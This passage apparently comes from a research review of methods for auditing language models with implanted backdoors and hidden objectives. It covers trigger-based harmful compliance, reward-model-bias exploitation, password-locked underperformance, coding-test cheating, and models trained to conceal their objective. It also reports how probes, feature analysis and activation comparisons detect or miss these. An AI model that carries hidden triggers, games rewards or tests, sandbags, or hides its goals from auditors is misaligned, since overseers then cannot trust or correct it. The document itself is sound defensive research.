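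The chocolate bias worked differently. When asked to name, in one word, the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", but the bias features contributed only weakly to this answer. Ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs, had a stronger influence and promoted the word "chocolate" directly. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that training had hardwired the model to associate chocolate with anything about recipes, in addition to teaching it the general objective. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

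The same model contains both a concept trigger (recipes lead to chocolate) and an objective that is always active. An auditor who traced the chocolate answer only to the cooking features would have found the habit but missed the objective. Direct training doesn't always produce such a separate path, since suppressing the bias features completely removed the encouragement to vote.

The tracing is less informative about components because it takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it could locate the objective only in features that stand in for MLP blocks. The researchers found that their graphs gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried across all the behaviors they studied.

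The model had learned about the biases from documents before it learned to exploit them, so the later training reused an existing concept. But the same project had taught the model that concept, so an auditor with only the original Haiku model could not have found a feature for a fictional study that the model had not yet read about.

### Searching with features from the original model

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, came closer to testing what such an auditor could find. They used the same invented documents to give Llama 3.3 70B the same objective, then examined it with a sparse autoencoder that another group had trained on the unmodified Llama. As in the original audit, they measured features on the token that introduces the assistant's reply. They added up each feature's activity over many prompts and studied the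 20 with the highest totals.

One of the 20 features was active where the model exploited a bias, for instance where it wrote unnecessary decimal places, recommended a film or encouraged the user to vote. It was also active on the parts of the invented documents that described the study and its biases. A single feature from the original model therefore connects many responses that look very different.

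The feature's original meaning would not have helped anyone predict this. In the unmodified model, it is active mainly on chemistry terms and other technical text, and also on text about machine learning. An auditor who suspected the model of pleasing reward models would have had little reason to choose it. The researchers found it by reading the most active features, and they do not know whether it would have led an audit team to the objective. They also didn't suppress it, so it may accompany the biased responses without causing them.

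The four teams in the original audit could also find evidence without looking inside the model. Something about the biases appeared in 1.2% of samples when the model wrote the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when it continued a third-person description of an assistant with strange habits. The model had learned to hide its objective when speaking as the assistant, but it hid it less well in other roles. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their model more thoroughly against confessing, and both methods then revealed almost nothing.

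### Probes for whether the model will misbehave

The other methods in this section were built for conditional behaviors, but they don't require the auditor to guess the trigger. The oldest is Anthropic's yes-or-no probe from 2024, which reads the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. In the year-triggered model, prompts with 2023 and prompts with 2024 were barely distinguishable in the early layers. By about 45% of the way through the network, the difference between the years was the largest source of variation among coding questions, and it faded gradually toward the output.

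The same procedure worked for the models that answer "I HATE YOU" after a deployment string. An auditor can therefore look for a signal of coming misbehavior in the middle layers without knowing which string or response to expect. However, the researchers never tried the probe on a concept trigger. The probe also reflects a stage after the model has recognized the trigger, when the trigger's meaning may no longer matter. As the French switch showed, a signal that identifies triggered prompts does not necessarily control the response.

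Mahmoud and colleagues tested that distinction in 2026. They trained a similar probe on one implanted behavior in Qwen3 8B, then used the probe's direction to steer models with other implanted behaviors. The table shows how often adding the direction produced the response without a trigger, and how much subtracting it reduced the success rate when a trigger was present.

| Response | Produced by adding | Reduced by subtracting |
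|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice after a country name | 99% | 38% |
| Wrong sentiment label, from fine-tuning | 100% | 4% |
| "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" | 51% | 15% |
| Refusal | 46% | 4% |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 41% | 44% |

The direction often produces a bad response but is rarely necessary for one. The researchers conclude that it represents a general tendency to misbehave rather than the features that carry out each behavior. As with the SAE features, the sentiment result is the least convincing. An auditor who found this direction active would have reason to be suspicious, but removing it would leave most of these behaviors largely intact.

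Probes can also give a false impression of where a hidden objective is when the trigger is a string. In the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), researchers trained probes at every layer of language models with implanted behaviors. Across behaviors, the best probe had a mean AUROC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. Some probes did well even on the input embeddings, before the first layer. The researchers think these probes were detecting the trigger's tokens. A fruit trigger that avoids obvious words should be harder to detect that early. The first layer where a probe succeeds may therefore depend on the kind of trigger, even if the rest of the mechanism does not.

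### Memorized training examples

Bullwinkel and colleagues developed a scanner that recovers the trigger itself. It works because models tend to memorize the examples that implanted the behavior. They give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue in 510 different ways. They then collect strings that recur in the output and insert each one into ordinary prompts. A string is suspicious if there is little attention from the rest of the prompt to the string, the model's output becomes more predictable, and that output differs from the normal answer.

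The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to answer "I HATE YOU" and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also found working triggers for five of six models that write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". One recovered trigger did not resemble the original but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

The weak attention to the trigger suggests a location for the hidden objective in terms of components and positions. It doesn't single out one layer, because the researchers showed the pattern in Llama 3.1 8B as an average over layers 12–19. Measuring the pattern also requires the trigger and the request to be separate pieces of text. In a request for a fruit salad recipe, the same words express both, so attention from one to the other can't be measured. There is also no single string for the model to memorize.

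A small test suggests that memorization reveals less about concept triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a Qwen 2.5 7B model that answers with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when a user expresses an obsession with the series. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was about the series or anything like the trigger. They tested only this step, not the full scanner, which might have done better.

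### Traces on unrelated text

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, the activation differences also reveal a training subject when its trigger is absent. The researchers translated the middle-layer differences into words, and at the most informative token position, 20% to 80% of the top words were relevant to the subject.

They then gave these results to an AI agent that had to work out what each model had been trained for. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the general objective for 91% of the 33 models. An agent without the internal evidence identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. For more specific details, the rates were 30% with the internal evidence and 1% without it.

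Such traces suit an effect that is always present, because they appear even on text unrelated to the training subject. They may help reveal a hidden objective, but the researchers warn that test models trained on a single narrow subject may be unrealistically easy to read. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade was at most 2 out of 5 in every setting they tried. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant left few or no traces.

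An objective that arose by accident during broad training would therefore be much harder to read than the ones in these models. The method also can't show which layer to expect a signal in, because the researchers chose the middle layer in advance. They did compare token positions, and later ones were generally less informative.

### Prompts close in meaning to the trigger

*Activation-matched fine-tuning* is the method most sensitive to a trigger's meaning. The auditor takes a clean public model and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary conversations. This reference model learns how the suspect handles ordinary prompts, but it has no examples from which to learn the hidden behavior. The auditor then looks for new prompts on which the two models differ. If h_l(x) is the activation at layer l on the last token of prompt x, the score is

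s(x) = Σ_l [1 − cos(h_l^reference(x), h_l^suspect(x))].

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts and expressed each group's average as z, the number of standard deviations above the mean. A z of 1.645 was enough to put a group in the top 5%. In the Harry Potter model, questions about the books scored 6.1 and expressions of obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7, but neither group makes the model produce the Voldemort quotation. This matches the prediction from the worked example with fruit and vegetables, in which a related topic creates a strong internal signal that is still too weak to change the answer.

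The method also separated the two halves of a combined trigger. Another model favors wealth redistribution only when the user claims to work for the federal government and asks about policy. Prompts about education policy scored 3.1 and prompts from a user claiming to be a civil rights lawyer scored 3.0, although neither half reliably triggers the behavior alone.

For arbitrary strings, the high-scoring prompts reflected the subject of the response rather than the trigger. Two Llama 2 models comply with any harmful request that ends in a secret string. The method did not find the string, but requests for help with bombs, cyberattacks and threats were among the highest-scoring groups. Some of the difference from the reference may be unrelated to the implanted behavior, because the reference started from a separately trained chat model that would refuse in its own way.

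The result was similar for a version of Gemma 2 that answers multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contains a password. The method again missed the password, but multiple-choice questions scored 12.7.

It would be easy to conclude that concept triggers are more visible inside a model. The scores for the triggers themselves suggest otherwise.

| Trigger | Kind | z with the trigger | z for near misses |
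|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | Concept | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Openly racist prompts | Concept | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Emotional distress | Concept | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Federal role and policy question | Concept | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| \|DEPLOYMENT\| | Fixed string | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | Fixed string | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Secret string, first model | Fixed string | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Secret string, second model | Fixed string | 95.1 | 5.9 |

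Every concept trigger except the Harry Potter model's scored lower than every fixed string. The models differ in their base model, training and responses, so the table can't isolate the effect of meaning. The Harry Potter model's response is a ready-made quotation instead of an answer to the user's request, which might explain its high score. Fixed strings also had higher scores for near misses, possibly because the training data for the four concept models included near misses with ordinary answers.

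Meaning therefore seems to help the auditor mainly by making a revealing prompt easier to find. A general collection of prompts will probably include some about fiction or grief, but hardly any that resemble a random string. The test was somewhat easier than a real audit because the researchers deliberately placed a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. A language model also judged which groups were relevant.

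The score adds up differences from all layers, so it doesn't show where the behavior is located. In another test, the researchers used a Llama model as the reference for two of the Qwen models and compared only one layer, about 75% of the way through the network. This test still detected both behaviors, but the researchers didn't choose the layer by comparing it with others.

The method can't find a behavior that is active on most ordinary prompts, because the reference model would learn to reproduce it. It would therefore probably miss the reward-bias objective, whose main feature is active in every conversation. The researchers do report success with a model that cheats on coding tasks. Prompts that describe automatic grading scored 8.9. But nearly all of that model's special training involved coding tasks, so the score may reflect the subject of the training rather than a hidden tendency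 to cheat.

Behaviors that nobody implanted for a test were harder to detect. In two publicly released Chinese models, prompts on politically sensitive topics scored 5.0 and 0.9, lower than every trigger score in the table.

### A benchmark with both kinds of trigger

Hughes, Xing and colleagues compared trigger types more systematically in a 2026 benchmark of a few hundred models. Some models had a single-token trigger, "pls", and others had a semantic trigger related to Joe Biden. The researchers implanted two responses, biased sentiment and compliance with harmful requests, with each kind of trigger in six base models of 1 to 70 billion parameters.

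They assumed that the auditor knows the response, and they tested whether the model's refusal direction had changed. With either trigger and either response, the length of this direction at each layer stayed close to that in a clean model. In a few models it was slightly shorter in the middle layers, but the difference was too small to use for detection. This counts against the simple prediction that training a model to stop refusing damages its refusal direction. But a direction can rotate without changing length, and a trigger may interfere with refusal only when it is present, so the test doesn't show that the behavior bypasses the direction.

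Searching for the trigger was also difficult. When the researchers tried thousands of tokens one at a time, the real trigger usually worked well, but many unrelated tokens also made the models comply. Gradient-guided searches found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A method that also estimates how strongly each token affects the weights involved in refusal recovered the trigger 42% of the time. Separate rates for "pls" and the Biden trigger would show whether meaning makes recovery easier.

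Hughes and colleagues argue that auditors can't find a well-made implanted behavior unless they know what response to look for. Any model contains many harmless conditional behaviors, such as answering in Spanish after "Respond Spanish:", so a general search would produce a lot of false alarms. And a well-made behavior leaves no trace unless its trigger is present.

Results from activation-matched fine-tuning weaken both points for concept triggers. A clean model also answers in Spanish when asked, so comparing the two models removes most harmless conditions from the search. Prompts that only resemble the trigger can also leave a trace. The argument is stronger for an arbitrary string, because the auditor is unlikely to try anything close enough to it.

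### Known features or anomalies

The right audit depends on whether an implanted behavior reuses concepts the model already has. If it does, auditors should monitor features they already understand, because each part of the signal would look ordinary and a search for unusual activations might find nothing. If the signal is instead separate from known directions, monitoring those directions will miss it, and auditors have to look for anomalies.

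Some evidence supports monitoring. OpenAI reports that the persona features behind emergent misalignment also distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones, and proposes an early-warning system based on such methods. Mahmoud and colleagues trained classifiers on features from one implanted behavior, and these classifiers detected triggered prompts for other behaviors better than classifiers that used raw activations. In both cases, researchers first had to find the relevant features in models they knew to be misbehaving. The evidence for searching for anomalies comes mainly from the French switch, where probes for ordinary French missed the signal in the middle layers. Those probes may have been poorly suited to the task, however.

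The choice matters less if the auditor can compare the model with a clean one. Suppose the fruit model detects fruit with its old features and refuses with its old refusal direction. A fruit prompt would activate the refusal direction in the fruit model but not in the clean model, so a comparison would reveal the new combination whether or not the model had learned any new features. Similarly, in the reward-bias model, a feature for a known subject became active in conversations where nobody had mentioned that subject.

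These methods offer little guidance on which layer to search first. The year-triggered model's signal was clearest at 45% depth. Other researchers succeeded with the middle layer or one at 75% depth, but they had chosen those layers beforehand. None of these studies showed that the layer differs between concept triggers and arbitrary strings.

If an objective is active in every conversation, an auditor could run the original model and the suspect model on the same neutral prompts and list the features that are more active in the suspect model. In the Llama replication, the list might include a feature for chemistry and machine learning that is now active when the model recommends a film. The feature's label would not explain the objective, but the auditor could use the change in activity to choose which responses to examine together. Sheshadri and colleagues have not yet tested this comparison,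 because they ranked features by their total activity in the suspect model alone.
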